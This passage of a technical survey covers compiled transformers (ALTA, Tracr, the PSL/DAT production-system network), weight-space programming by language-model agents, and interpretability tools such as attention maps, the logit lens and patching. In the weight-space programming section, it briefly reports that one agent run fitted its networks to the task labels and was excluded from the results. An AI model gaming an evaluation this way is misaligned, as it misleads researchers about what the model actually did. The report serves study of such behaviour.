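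The feed-forward layer needs seven rules, and each becomes one neuron. One rule changes the parity from 1 to 0 if done is 0 and done_left, parity_left and parity are all 1. Its neuron adds up the dimensions for these four conditions and subtracts 3. The activation function limits the result to between 0 and 1, so the neuron is on only if all four conditions hold. When it is on, it subtracts 1 from the dimension for "parity = 1" and adds 1 to the dimension for "parity = 0". Four of the other rules erase the fetched values after use, because the next attention step will add new values to the same dimensions.

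### Training on a program's traces

The ALTA software can also run a program symbolically and record every variable at every step. Shaw and colleagues used these traces to find out why transformers fail to learn algorithms they can express. They compiled all the weights except those of the feed-forward layer, which they trained to predict the variables after each step from the variables before it.

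They did this for three parity programs. Two are sequential, like the one above, but one finds the neighbour on the left by its absolute position number and the other by its relative distance. The third, called Sum + Modulo, counts all the ones with a single attention head and then looks up whether the count is odd. Training strings had up to 20 bits and test strings up to 40. For comparison, Shaw and colleagues trained eight ordinary transformers on inputs and answers alone, with 8 or 40 layers, shared or separate weights, and relative or absolute positions. The accuracies, in percent, were:

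| Training | Up to 20 bits | More than 20 bits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces, sequential with relative positions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Traces, sequential with absolute positions | 100 | 52 | 51 |
| Traces, Sum + Modulo | 100 | 78 | 50 |
| Answers only, four models with relative positions | 100 | 54–65 | 48–52 |
| Answers only, four models with absolute positions | 100 | 49–52 | 50–52 |

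Guessing gives 50% accuracy. All three programs are correct when compiled, so the failures come from what the training data leave out. If the program refers to positions by number, a model trained on 20 positions never learns what to do at position 21. A model that looks up counts can handle a 30-bit string with only 12 ones, but it never learns whether 21 is odd. The relative program has no such gaps, because short strings use all seven of its rules.

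Shaw and colleagues could predict these outcomes without training a model. They deleted from each program the rules and position values that the training strings never used, then ran the reduced program on the test strings. The reduced programs failed in the same places as the trained models. Shaw and colleagues also proved a theorem that partly explains these results. If the training data use every rule and every condition, any small change to a single weight of the compiled feed-forward layer increases the loss. If some rule or condition goes unused, at least one weight can change without affecting the fit to the data. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach the compiled weights.

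Among the models trained only on answers, those with relative positions behaved like Sum + Modulo. They got some longer strings right, but only when that number of ones had appeared in training. This is surprising if training favours short programs, since Sum + Modulo needs 31 rules to cover the training data and the relative program needs only seven. Shaw and colleagues point out that Sum + Modulo needs the fewest layers, which may matter more. Their evidence is the pattern of right and wrong answers, so the networks may have computed parity in some other way.

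Two larger programs show the same contrast between what a transformer can express and what it learns. An addition program with 884 rules was correct on every tested pair of numbers of up to 50 digits. The other program solves SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Its variables have more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations of values, but its compiled feed-forward layer needs fewer than 2,000 neurons. The longest commands can take 512 layers to process. Transformers trained in the ordinary way on SCAN, with up to 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers, did poorly on the difficult test sets, and adding layers didn't help.

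### Weights written by language models

Tracr and ALTA each need a program written in a special language. In November 2026, several groups had language models write the weights directly. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave frontier models the description and source code of a game and asked for a network that plays it. Judging by their notes, the models first designed a rule-based strategy and then chose weights to implement it. In one network, only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero, and the large weights in the second layer made the units work as on/off switches. Every model still scored higher when it wrote its strategy as ordinary code than as weights.

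*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on a wider range of tasks. The coding agents were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Each agent received a small transformer with an empty function for setting its weights. It could change the architecture, but it could not train the network or compute the answer outside it. After each attempt, the agent was shown the transformer's accuracy on 200 examples, and it revised the weights about 39 times per run.

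Thirteen of the 17 tasks were algorithmic, including five-digit multiplication, sorting, edit distance and finding the smallest prime factor of a number. Each agent attempted every task twice. On the algorithmic tasks, all 26 Opus runs reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples, and Sonnet and Haiku each did so in 25 of 26 runs. The agents differed more in the size of their networks. Among networks that got all 200 visible examples right, the smallest found for a task had a median of 166 parameters with Opus, 41,600 with Sonnet and 100,000 with Haiku.

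Most of the networks carry out textbook methods. One network finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers $A$ and $B$ by repeatedly replacing them with $|A - B|$ and the smaller of the two until one of them is zero. It uses a block of three neurons that runs 1,000 times.

The other four tasks involved language and have no exact algorithm. Opus reached 87.3% accuracy in sorting questions into six types, using about 400 keyword patterns in a fixed order of priority. To judge whether a film review is positive, it wrote 1,515 word patterns and a rule that reverses positive evidence after a negation. It failed at deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, where the networks did worse than always giving the more common answer.

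Because the agents had this freedom, Mehta and colleagues reran the weight-setting code on altered task data to see whether the weights changed. The weights never changed for Opus or Haiku in the cases that could be checked, but one Sonnet run had fitted its networks to the labels, and the results exclude it. To measure how understandable the networks were, they had Opus describe the best one for each task in at most 200 words and had a fresh session rebuild it from the description. The rebuilt networks were perfect on the algorithmic tasks, but so were networks that a session wrote without any description, so accuracy on these tasks is not evidence that the originals were understandable. Size is more informative, because the rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times for those written without a description.

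A network can be hard to follow even when its description fits in 200 words. The multiplication network, for example, gives one position such a large attention score that the softmax behaves like a plain exponential, and the network fails at ordinary numerical precision.

Mehta and colleagues also had agents write features for predicting brain activity, with a regression fitted on top. For images, 14 explicit computations predicted responses in early visual areas better than the best of seven classical models (a correlation of 0.443 against 0.400) and about as well as AlexNet, a trained image network. They predicted responses in higher visual areas less well than AlexNet (0.317 against 0.391). Mehta and colleagues attribute this to a lack of depth, because the agents combined familiar operations in only a few stages.

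### Compiled models as known answers

Researchers can test an interpretability tool by running it on a compiled network's weights and checking whether it recovers the program's variables and connections. Lindner and colleagues proposed this as a main use of Tracr, and others soon used Tracr networks to test a method that finds circuits automatically. Researchers have also trained decompilers on Tracr networks, since each comes with its source program. Networks written by agents are less reliable for this purpose, because researchers have to rely on the agent's own account of how the network works.

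Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. Each variable has its own labelled dimensions, most weights are zero, and attention is almost perfectly sharp. A tool that only works on such networks could pass every test on compiled models and then fail on a language model. Lindner and colleagues accept this, and advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement. They add that a sound method might also fail on compiled models because it depends on some property of trained networks that compiled ones lack.

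Some remedies change the compiled network without changing its program. Rotating the residual stream hides the labelled dimensions and preserves the network's behaviour, but the variables still don't overlap. Compression makes them overlap, but the network may then no longer follow the program exactly, as happened in the sorting example.

*InterpBench* (2024) trains new networks to follow the compiled circuits. The method copies an internal value from one input's run into another's, does the same at the matching point in the program, and trains the network until its output matches the program's. It also trains the parts outside the circuit to have no effect on the answer. Without this second requirement, the networks did not implement the circuits correctly. The resulting benchmark has 86 transformers with known circuits and weights learned by gradient descent. On these, the circuit-finding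 method ACDC did substantially better than Subnetwork Probing, and about as well as a version of Edge Attribution Patching, which estimates the importance of each connection from gradients. The networks are very small, and each performs only one algorithm, while a language model performs many.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* used varied networks of this kind to test a method for telling whether two models share an algorithm. Six hand-coded RASP transformers decided whether a list of ten numbers was a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sorted the list first, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Each had 100 variants that used the same algorithm with different architectures and weights. When the method compared internal representations, variants of one algorithm scored high on similarity. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other, while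 sorting and counting algorithms averaged only 0.01. All 600 networks solved the task with at least 96% accuracy, so the scores reflected which algorithm a network used rather than whether it could do the task.

A known mechanism can also be built into an ordinarily trained model. *A CPU Inside an LLM* compiles exact circuits into the weights of a pretrained language model without further training. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes related projects that build a processor into Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model. The paper's own method adds layers that reproduce a small trained network exactly. The rest of such a model is as realistic as possible, but the compiled part still has the sparse, hand-set weights that prompted the objection.

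## Production rules and the Discrete-Attention-only Transformer

The operations in RASP and ALTA are based on the transformer's layers. Smolensky's group at Microsoft Research started instead from the production system, an older idea in symbolic AI. A production is a rule with a condition and an action. When the symbols in a shared workspace meet the condition, the action changes the workspace. Several theories of human cognition describe thinking as a production system.

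Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, wanted to know how a transformer could manipulate symbols without regard to their meaning. Critics had argued since the 1980s that neural networks are unsuited to this. Yet language models often pick up a pattern from a single example in the prompt and apply it to new material, an ability known as in-context learning. The group built a network by hand that does the same, and described it at four levels:

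| Level | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| Templatic generation | the task, as pairs of prompts and continuations |
| PSL (Production System Language) | productions that read and write named variables |
| QKVL | the contents of each layer's queries, keys and values, still as symbols |
| DAT (Discrete-Attention-only Transformer) | the numerical weights |

One compiler translates PSL into QKVL, and another translates QKVL into weights.

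### Filling in a template

A prompt contains one worked example and a new question of the same form. The main test case, called Swap, looks like this:

```
example:       Q B C V D E A D E V B C
new question:  Q F G V J K L A
continuation:  J K L V F G
```

The first two lines together form the prompt. Q and A mark the start of a question and an answer. The example turns "B C V D E" into "D E V B C", so the template is "x V y becomes y V x". In the new question, x is "F G" and y is "J K L". V is a delimiter, a fixed symbol that appears in both questions. The strings that fill x and y, called constituents, change from one question to the next.

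The symbols have no meaning, so a network can't answer from general knowledge. If the prompt used the word "twice", a language model might repeat a string because it learned the word's meaning in training, without working out any template.

Smolensky and colleagues also required that no symbol occur twice within a question or within an answer. This makes it easier to match strings between them, but it rules out some natural templates. An algebraic formula with several pairs of parentheses, for example, needs a different symbol for each pair.

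### How language models and small networks did

In September and October 2024, Smolensky and colleagues gave 100 such prompts, made of two-letter nonsense words and punctuation marks, to each of 12 language models. GPT-4 did best, with 75% correct. Llama 3.1 405B reached 60%, GPT-4o 57%, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48% each, and Llama 3.1 8B only 5%. Newer models were not always better, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 18%. With 100 prompts, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points. Much stronger models have since replaced all 12.

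The group also trained six small networks from scratch on about 280,000 prompts. The training prompts had one, two or four constituents, each with one, two or four symbols. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Network | Prompts like those in training | New symbols | Seven symbols per constituent | Seven constituents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder transformer | 85.7 | 0.5 | 63.4 | 18.3 |
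| Decoder-only transformer | 100.0 | 0.7 | 69.1 | 22.5 |
| Decoder-only, no feed-forward layers | 99.9 | 0.7 | 71.2 | 33.5 |
| Mamba (a recent recurrent design) | 91.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 7.4 |
| LSTM with attention (an older recurrent design) | 64.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Convolutional network | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Only the transformers handled longer constituents at all well. Removing the feed-forward layers did not hurt their performance, which makes sense for a task that only moves symbols around. But every network failed on new symbols, which were upper-case words that had appeared in training only in prompts asking for a single symbol to be repeated. Smolensky and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned something tied to particular symbols instead of an abstract pattern. The failure may be partly due to the vectors for those words, which had little training in any other role.

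### Productions in PSL

A PSL program keeps a set of variables at every position. Some of them record how the prompt divides into parts. For the second half of the Swap prompt and the first generated symbol, they end up with these values:

| Position | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | Q | F | G | V | J | K | L | A | J |
| Region | CQ | CQ | CQ | CQ | CQ | CQ | CQ | CA | CA |
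| Field | FQ | F1 | F1 | FV | F2 | F2 | F2 | FA | F2 |
| Index | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The regions CQ and CA are the new question and its answer, and XQ and XA are the example's question and answer. A field is one slot of the template, either a delimiter or a constituent. The index is 0 at the first symbol of a field and 1 at the rest.

In every production, N stands for the position to update and n for the position it reads from. The production that continues a constituent already under way is, in simplified form:

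```
condition:  symbol[n-1] = symbol[N],  region[n-1] = CQ,  index[n] = 1
action:     symbol[N] := symbol[n],   field[N] := field[n],
            region[N] := CA,          index[N] := 1
```

At N = 21 the symbol is J. The only position in the new question that follows a J is 18, so the action writes K at position 21. After the last layer, the network copies the state of position 21, except for the position number, to position 22, and K becomes the next symbol of the continuation. The production works like an induction head that searches only the new question.

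Once the network has produced L, field F2 is complete and other productions apply. They find where F2 ended in the example's answer, identify FV as the next field, and fetch the first symbol of FV from the new question. If the next field occurs only in answers, as when a template adds a fixed word, they fetch the symbol from the example's answer. PSL uses flags to express the equivalent of "if" and "else". The production for continuing a constituent sets a flag whenever it applies, and the others require that flag to be 0.

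The full program has 24 productions for parsing the prompt and seven for generating the continuation. The parser recognizes a delimiter inside a question as a symbol that occurs in both questions. One production therefore has to look ahead from the example to the new question, which the attention heads of a text-generating model can't do. PSL can also repeat a block of productions until nothing changes, which the parser uses to spread a region label to the right, one position at a time.

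### Compiling one production by hand

Another production in the parser handles delimiters in the new question. If a symbol there also occurs in the example's question, the production marks it as a delimiter and gives it the same field:

```
condition:  region[n] = XQ,  region[N] = CQ,  symbol[n] = symbol[N]
action:     type[N] := delimiter,  field[N] := field[n]
```

The compiler gives each test in the condition its own slot in the query and in the key:

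| Test | Query at N | Key at n |
|---|---|---|
| region[N] = CQ | region of N | CQ |
| region[n] = XQ | XQ | region of n |
| symbol[n] = symbol[N] | symbol of N | symbol of n |

The query and key agree in all three slots exactly when the condition holds. In a test that concerns only one of the two positions, the other position supplies the constant. The action becomes the value at n, which contains "delimiter" for the type and the field of n for the field. (The full version has one more slot, which checks that parsing is still under way.)

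For the V at position 16, the query is CQ, XQ, V. Four of the keys it meets are:

| Position | Symbol and region | Key | Slots that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | V in the example's question | CQ, XQ, V | 3 |
| 5 | D in the example's question | CQ, XQ, D | 2 |
| 10 | V in the example's answer | CQ, XA, V | 2 |
| 16 | V in the new question | CQ, CQ, V | 2 |

Only position 4 matches in every slot, so position 16 takes its value from there. The F at position 14 has no complete match, so the production leaves it unchanged.

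The parser initially names each field after its position's number. Before this step, position 4 is in field 4 and position 16 is in field 16. After it, both are in field 4, which is labeled FV in the earlier table for readability.

### The equations of the DAT

The DAT has one attention head per layer and no feed-forward layers or layer normalization. Each layer carries out one production. A cell is the state of one position in one layer, described by five attribute vectors: the input $\mathbf{i}$, query $\mathbf{q}$, key $\mathbf{k}$, value $\mathbf{v}$ and output $\mathbf{o}$. All five have the same layout, with one register for each variable and one entry in the register for each possible value. The entry for the variable's value is 1 and the others are 0, or all are 0 if the variable has no value.

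The query, key and value each come from the input through a matrix and a bias vector, for example

$$\mathbf{k}[n] = \mathbf{i}[n]\,W_k + \mathbf{b}_k.$$

The compiler copies one variable into another's register by putting an identity matrix in the block of $W_k$ that connects them. It puts constants in $\mathbf{b}_k$. For the test "not equal to c", the register has a 0 for c and a 1 for every other value. The default settings give 41 registers of 96 entries each, so a vector has 3,936 entries and each matrix has about 15.5 million.

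Attention goes to the first position with an exact match:

$$\alpha(N) = \min\left\{\, n : \frac{\mathbf{q}[N]\cdot\mathbf{k}[n]}{\lVert \mathbf{q}[N]\rVert^2} = 1 \right\}.$$

In the example, the dot product is the number of slots that agree, and the squared length of the query is the number of slots it fills. Position 4 therefore scores 3/3 = 1, while positions 5, 10 and 16 score 2/3 and get no attention. If several positions match, the head reads from the leftmost, unless the production specifies the rightmost.

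With $n = \alpha(N)$, the output is

$$\mathbf{o}[N] = \text{DATnorm}\big(\mathbf{i}[N] + 2\,\mathbf{v}[n]\big).$$

DATnorm treats each register separately. It sets the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0, and leaves an empty register empty. The factor of 2 lets a new value outweigh the old one, and any number above 1 would do. For the V at position 16, with $n = 4$, the calculation is:

| Register (entries shown) | $\mathbf{i}[16]$ | $\mathbf{v}[4]$ | $\mathbf{i} + 2\mathbf{v}$ | $\mathbf{o}[16]$ |
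|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type (unset, constituent, delimiter) | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Field (4, 16) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Symbol (V, J) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The type changes from unset to delimiter, the field changes from 16 to 4, and the symbol stays the same because the value vector has nothing in that register.

If no position matches, the output equals the input, so the DAT doesn't need Tracr's start token. DATnorm also removes old values automatically, whereas ALTA needs extra rules to erase them. However, a DAT head never averages over positions, so it can't count letters in one step as the RASP histogram does.

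### Testing the compiled network

Smolensky and colleagues ran the compiled network on nine hand-written prompts, including Swap, a change from active to passive voice and a rule of propositional logic. It completed all of them correctly. They then took the first 1,000 prompts from each of four test sets: ordinary prompts, new symbols, seven symbols per constituent, and seven constituents. It got every one right. (They also released a simulator, dat_explorer, that displays the state of each cell.)

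The trained networks had scored below 2% on new symbols, but the comparison is weak evidence about the two architectures because the programmers knew the rules of the task. They wrote productions that compare symbols without referring to any particular word except the markers. The perfect scores are evidence that the program is correct and that the compilers preserve it.

### PSL can express any computation

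A Turing machine is a standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one cell of the tape at a time, and an internal state. Each instruction has the form "in state $\sigma_0$, reading $S_0$, write $S_1$, go to state $\sigma_1$ and move one cell left or right". A language is Turing-complete if it can simulate every Turing machine, which means it can compute anything that any computer can.

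Smolensky and colleagues proved that PSL is Turing-complete by translating each instruction into five productions. Every position of the network stands for one cell of the tape. It has a variable for the symbol, a copy of the machine's state, and a head marker that is 1 at the head and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the tape is A B C, the head is on B, and the instruction is to write X, go to state $\sigma_1$ and move right:

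| After this step | Symbols | Head marker | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C | 0, 1, 0 | $\sigma_0, \sigma_0, \sigma_0$ |
| Carry out the instruction at the head | A X C | 0, R, 0 | $\sigma_0, \sigma_1, \sigma_0$ |
| Activate the cell to the right of an R | A X C | 0, R, 1 | $\sigma_0, \sigma_1, \sigma_1$ |
| Clear the old marker | A X C | 0, 0, 1 | $\sigma_0, \sigma_1, \sigma_1$ |
| Copy the state from the head to every cell | A X C | 0, 0, 1 | $\sigma_1, \sigma_1, \sigma_1$ |

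The fifth production handles moves to the left. The network repeats the productions for all the instructions until none of them applies.

This version builds the Turing machine's instructions into the weights, using five layers per instruction. A second version stores the instructions in the prompt, one per cell, and looks up the one that matches the current state and symbol. It needs only five layers in total for any Turing machine, but the prompt cells have to start with values in several extra variables.

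The proof relies on repeating layers without limit and on heads that can read from later positions, neither of which standard text-generating transformers have. B-RASP, which has similar attention but no repeated blocks, is far less powerful. A real DAT also has a fixed number of positions and values per register, so it can only run computations that fit on its tape.

### Declarative and procedural variables

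In the online appendices to the 2025 journal version, Smolensky and colleagues describe RASP's variables as procedural and PSL's as declarative. A RASP variable is the result of one step in a calculation. In the Tracr example, only one component writes to `frac_prevs`. A PSL variable is a property of the symbol at a position, such as its field, and any production can read or change it. For example, the field of the V at position 16 starts as 16 and later becomes 4, in the same register.

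A researcher can therefore read a symbol's field from the same place in every layer of the DAT, but has to check which production last wrote it. In a Tracr network, a variable's name identifies the step that produced it, but each new result takes up additional dimensions.

A PSL production can also test several variables at once, whereas Tracr can't compile combined selectors. PSL can join these tests only with "and", but a single test can accept any of several values.

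PSL lacks RASP's element-wise operations because the DAT has no feed-forward layers. A production can copy a value, write a constant or compare neighbouring positions, but it can't add two numbers in one step. ALTA falls between PSL and RASP. Its rules overwrite named variables, as productions do, but they run in the feed-forward layer and test only information already at one position. A production, by contrast, fetches information and applies a rule to it in a single attention step.

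### Does a trained model do anything similar?

According to the abstract of the journal version, the work concerns what transformers can compute, not what they can learn. Smolensky and colleagues leave open whether trained language models fill in templates this way. The DAT also differs from those models in several ways, including its exact matching and lack of feed-forward layers. During generation, it passes on the whole state of a position, while a language model passes on only the chosen token.

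There is some reason to doubt that trained transformers work like the DAT. The decoder-only transformers had six layers with one head each, far too few to run 31 productions one at a time. A trained network could still use similar steps if it combined several productions in one layer. The failures on new symbols are harder to reconcile with the DAT's program, which treats all ordinary symbols alike.

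The tidy registers are less of an obstacle. Smolensky and colleagues show that the DAT's computation also works when each variable is spread over many neurons. In this scheme, a tensor product representation, the state of a cell is

$$T = \sum_i \mathbf{r}_i \otimes \mathbf{f}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{r}_i$ is a vector for the variable and $\mathbf{f}_i$ a vector for its value. If the $\mathbf{r}_i$ are at right angles to one another and have length 1, multiplying $T$ by $\mathbf{r}_i$ gives back $\mathbf{f}_i$ exactly. The one-hot registers are a special case. A trained model could therefore store such variables even if none of its neurons had a clear meaning. However, the construction assumes that variables don't interfere with each other, so it doesn't cover superposition.

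Smolensky and colleagues offer several hypotheses that researchers could test on a trained model:

- For a given production, some head attends to the same positions as the production does.
- In some subspace, that head's input, query, key and value vectors match those of the DAT after a linear transformation.
- Some part of the residual stream is the same for all the symbols of one constituent.
- Some weight matrices contain blocks that copy a variable from one subspace to another, as the identity blocks do in the DAT.

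They suggest using attention patterns only as a first screen for candidate heads. The hypotheses allow any head, any subspace and any linear transformation, so a search over a large model is likely to find some good fits by chance.

Interventions are a stronger test. The DISCOVER method approximates a network's hidden vectors as sums of variable-value pairs, so a researcher can replace one value with another. In earlier work on a recurrent network trained on SCAN, replacing the contribution of "twice" with that of "thrice" changed the output to the correct actions for the new command.

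Feng and Steinhardt (2023) also provide some evidence from a language model, using prompts that list where two people live and end with a question about one of them. For each person, the model added the same identifier to the vectors for the person and the matching place, in a subspace set aside for such identifiers. Smolensky and colleagues compare these identifiers to their region labels. The finding supports the idea that trained models label which parts of a prompt belong together, but the study didn't test the productions that would use the labels.

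## Viewing a computation layer by layer: attribute vectors and attention targets

Each variable in a DAT has its own register, so software can print the state of any position in any layer as a list of names and values. dat_explorer, the simulator from Smolensky and colleagues, does this. The user picks a PSL program from a menu and enters a prompt. The software compiles the program into weights, runs the network and shows the cells in a scrollable view arranged by position and layer.

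For every layer, the software saves the input, query, key, value and output vectors, along with the attention weights. A cell has too many registers to print at once, so it displays only those the user chooses to watch, and a tooltip lists the rest. The display also shows each production's QKVL code, and the network's continuation next to the correct one.

For each cell, dat_explorer also shows the attention target. A DAT head reads from one position or none, so the target fully describes the cell's attention. In an ordinary transformer, a full description requires a weight for every earlier position in every head.

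### The Swap prompt, layer by layer

The Swap prompt consists of the example, Q B C V D E A D E V B C, at positions 1 to 12, and the new question, Q F G V J K L A, at positions 13 to 20. The correct continuation is J K L V F G. The program has 31 productions and therefore 31 layers, counting repeated layers once. Working through the productions in order gives these stages:

| Layers | What happens |
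|---|---|
| 1–2 | Each position gets its own number as a provisional field and records the symbol to its left |
| 3–12 | The network labels the two questions and two answers as regions |
| 13–15 | It identifies V as a delimiter |
| 16–18 | It matches the constituents of the example's question and answer, and sets the remaining types |
| 19–22 | It carries the field names over to the new question |
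| 23–24 | It marks the first symbol of each field and ends the parsing |
| 25–31 | It finds and copies the next symbol |

Layer 3 marks position 1 as the start of the example's question. Layers 5 and 6 then extend this region label by one position per pass, reaching position 12 after 11 passes. At that point the label still covers the example's answer, which layers 9 to 12 relabel.

Assigning the fields takes more than one step because the network must match symbols that play the same role. In layer 16, the D at position 8 reads from the D at position 5 and takes on the same field, which links the example's answer to its question. The new question has no D, so layer 20 uses the delimiters instead. J at position 17 comes right after V, as D does at position 5, so J gets D's field. Layers 21 and 22 then extend the field to K and L.

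The registers of position 17 change as follows. Field 5 is the slot called F2 in the earlier tables, CQ is the new question, and an index of 0 marks the first symbol of a field.

| After layer | Attention target | Region | Type | Field | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | unset | unset | 17 | 1 |
| 8 (fourth pass) | 17 | CQ | unset | 17 | 1 |
| 18 | 17 | CQ | constituent | 17 | 1 |
| 20 | 5 | CQ | constituent | 5 (F2) | 1 |
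| 23 | 17 | CQ | constituent | 5 (F2) | 0 |

Generation starts at position 20, the last position of the prompt. Layer 27 holds the production that continues a constituent, and layers 29 and 30 apply only where it finds no match. The attention targets at three positions are:

| Layer | Position 20 (A) | Position 21 (J) | Position 23 (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27: continue the field | no match | 18, writes K | no match |
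| 29: find the next field | 8, finds F2 | does not apply | 10, finds FV |
| 30: copy its first symbol | 17, writes J | does not apply | 16, writes V |

At position 20, getting from the template to its contents therefore takes two attention steps. The head first reads the slot's name from the example at position 8, then the slot's content from position 17. At position 21, one step is enough because K follows J.

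The attention targets alone would show much less. In 13 of the 31 layers a position can read only from itself, and in another eight only from its left neighbour. Layers 1, 8, 18 and 23 all have the same target at position 17, but they change four different registers. Only the remaining ten layers can read from farther away, and even there a target can be misleading. In layer 13, the V at position 4 attends to the V at position 16, but every position in that layer supplies the same value, the constant "delimiter", so all that matters is that a match exists.

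### Tracr's residual stream, one panel per layer

Smolensky and colleagues call the simulator Transformer Explorer in their online appendices. Lindner and colleagues had already printed a simpler, static picture of a Tracr network, although the appendices state that earlier work had no visualization tools. The picture has one panel for the input and one for each attention or feed-forward part. The columns of each panel are the input tokens, and the rows are the named dimensions of the residual stream, such as `tokens:x`, `indices:3` or `is_x`. Red marks the entries that have just changed.

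For the program that calculates the fraction of "x" tokens, the `is_x` row fills in after the first feed-forward part and the `frac_prevs` row after the second attention part. The panels for the two idle parts have no red entries.

Their picture for sorting has more going on. On the input 3, 5, 4, 2, the rows that change should contain:

| Panel | Row | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | unfinished count | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
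| Feed-forward 1 | `target_pos` | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Attention 2 | `sort` | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Feed-forward 2 | none | | | | |

The fractions are start-token averages like those in the histogram program. The feed-forward part converts them into places in the sorted order. In the second attention part, each position copies the number whose `target_pos` equals its own index.

This picture doesn't show attention targets. A reader can see that the first position now holds a 2, but has to work out from the `target_pos` row that the 2 came from the last position. Old results do stay visible up to the last panel, whereas in dat_explorer a researcher has to scroll back through the layers to see that J's field used to be 17.

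### Attention maps, and whether they explain anything

Ordinary models have no labelled registers, so researchers often start with the attention weights. An attention map shows one head's weights as a grid, with a row for each position that reads and a column for each position it can read from. Darker squares usually mean larger weights. An induction head, for example, appears as a diagonal stripe on repeated text.

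In 2019, researchers argued over whether attention maps explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers and question-answering models, mostly recurrent networks with a single attention step. The attention weights often correlated poorly with other measures of which words mattered. For many inputs, they could also find a very different set of weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that a map of the original weights therefore doesn't show why the model made its prediction.

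Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that how the alternative weights are obtained matters. Jain and Wallace had adjusted them separately for each input, after training, with the rest of the network fixed. This shows that the final step can give similar predictions with other weights, but not that a trained model would use those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to give similar predictions with different attention. They then used the weights from each model to guide a simpler classifier that processed each word separately. The original weights helped more than the alternative ones, so they contained information about which words were useful. On some datasets, however, uniform attention did about as well as learned attention, so the learned weights can explain little of the model's performance there.

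The two sides were partly using different standards. Jain and Wallace wanted the weights to account for the prediction uniquely, while Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted one plausible account among several. Neither standard is quite enough for recovering a program. An attention map corresponds to the select operation, since it records which positions a head reads from. It leaves out the comparison that determined those positions and the values the head copied from them. Layer 13 of the Swap program has a perfectly sharp map, but the map doesn't show that the head copied only a constant.

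By the middle layers of a transformer, the vector at a position contains information from other positions, a further complication that the one-step models of 2019 mostly lacked. A head that attends to position 17 may be reading information that an earlier layer moved there and that has little to do with the token at that position. In the DAT, this happens whenever a production reads a field name. In a language model, nobody has labelled the registers, so the attention map shows which vector the head read but not which part of it mattered.

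### The choice of basis

To read the vector itself, a researcher has to decide which of its directions to treat as variables. The compilers choose these directions for Tracr and the DAT. Training doesn't determine them uniquely, because a rotated residual stream can support the same behaviour.

Take only the two entries of a DAT field register that stand for fields 4 and 16, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

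| Field | Original entries | Rotated entries |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 16 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |

Neither number in the rotated register means "field 4" any more. But the dot product of two equal fields is still 1, and that of two different fields is still 0. In general, for any rotation $R$,

$$(\mathbf{q}R)\cdot(\mathbf{k}R) = \mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k},$$

so every query matches the same keys as before. The attention targets do not depend on the basis, whereas the labels in the grid do. For vectors like these, Smolensky and colleagues define a version of the normalization step that picks the nearest valid value instead of the largest entry. Their software uses only the unrotated version.

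Accurate labels can also become inaccurate when a network's encoding changes. The compressed sorting network of Lindner and colleagues changed how it stores `target_pos`, so a panel with the old row names would make it look as if there were an error when there is none.

### The logit lens

One basis comes with every language model, because the output layer has a direction for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 using GPT-2, applies that output layer too early. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, the lens calculates

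$$\text{logits}_\ell = U\,\text{LN}(h_\ell),$$

where LN is the model's final layer normalization and $U$ is the matrix of output directions. The result is a set of token scores for each position and layer, and a table of the top-scoring tokens shows roughly when the model settles on its prediction. In GPT-2, the guesses often became sensible in the middle layers and then changed gradually into the final answer.

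The lens works because all layers add to the same stream, but a middle layer may not store its results in the directions that the output layer reads. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) reports that the original method gives implausible results for some models. It introduces a small translation for each layer, trained to bring the layer's decoded predictions closer to the final ones. This makes the table easier to read, but some of its contents may come from the translation.

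The lens also misses anything that isn't a candidate for the next token. At position 20 of the Swap prompt, where the DAT would read its output from the symbol register, the lens would show A after each of the first 29 layers and J from layer 30 on. It would show nothing about regions, fields or delimiters, which make up most of the computation, so a sudden change in the lens's output can be the last step of a long process.

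### Patching by layer and position

An attention map or a logit lens only observes a normal run of the model. Patching changes the run. The researcher prepares two inputs, $x$ and $x'$, that differ in one controlled way, and runs the model on both. In a further run on $x$, the researcher replaces the vector at one position $i$ and layer $\ell$ with its value from the other run,

$$h_\ell[i](x) \leftarrow h_\ell[i](x'),$$

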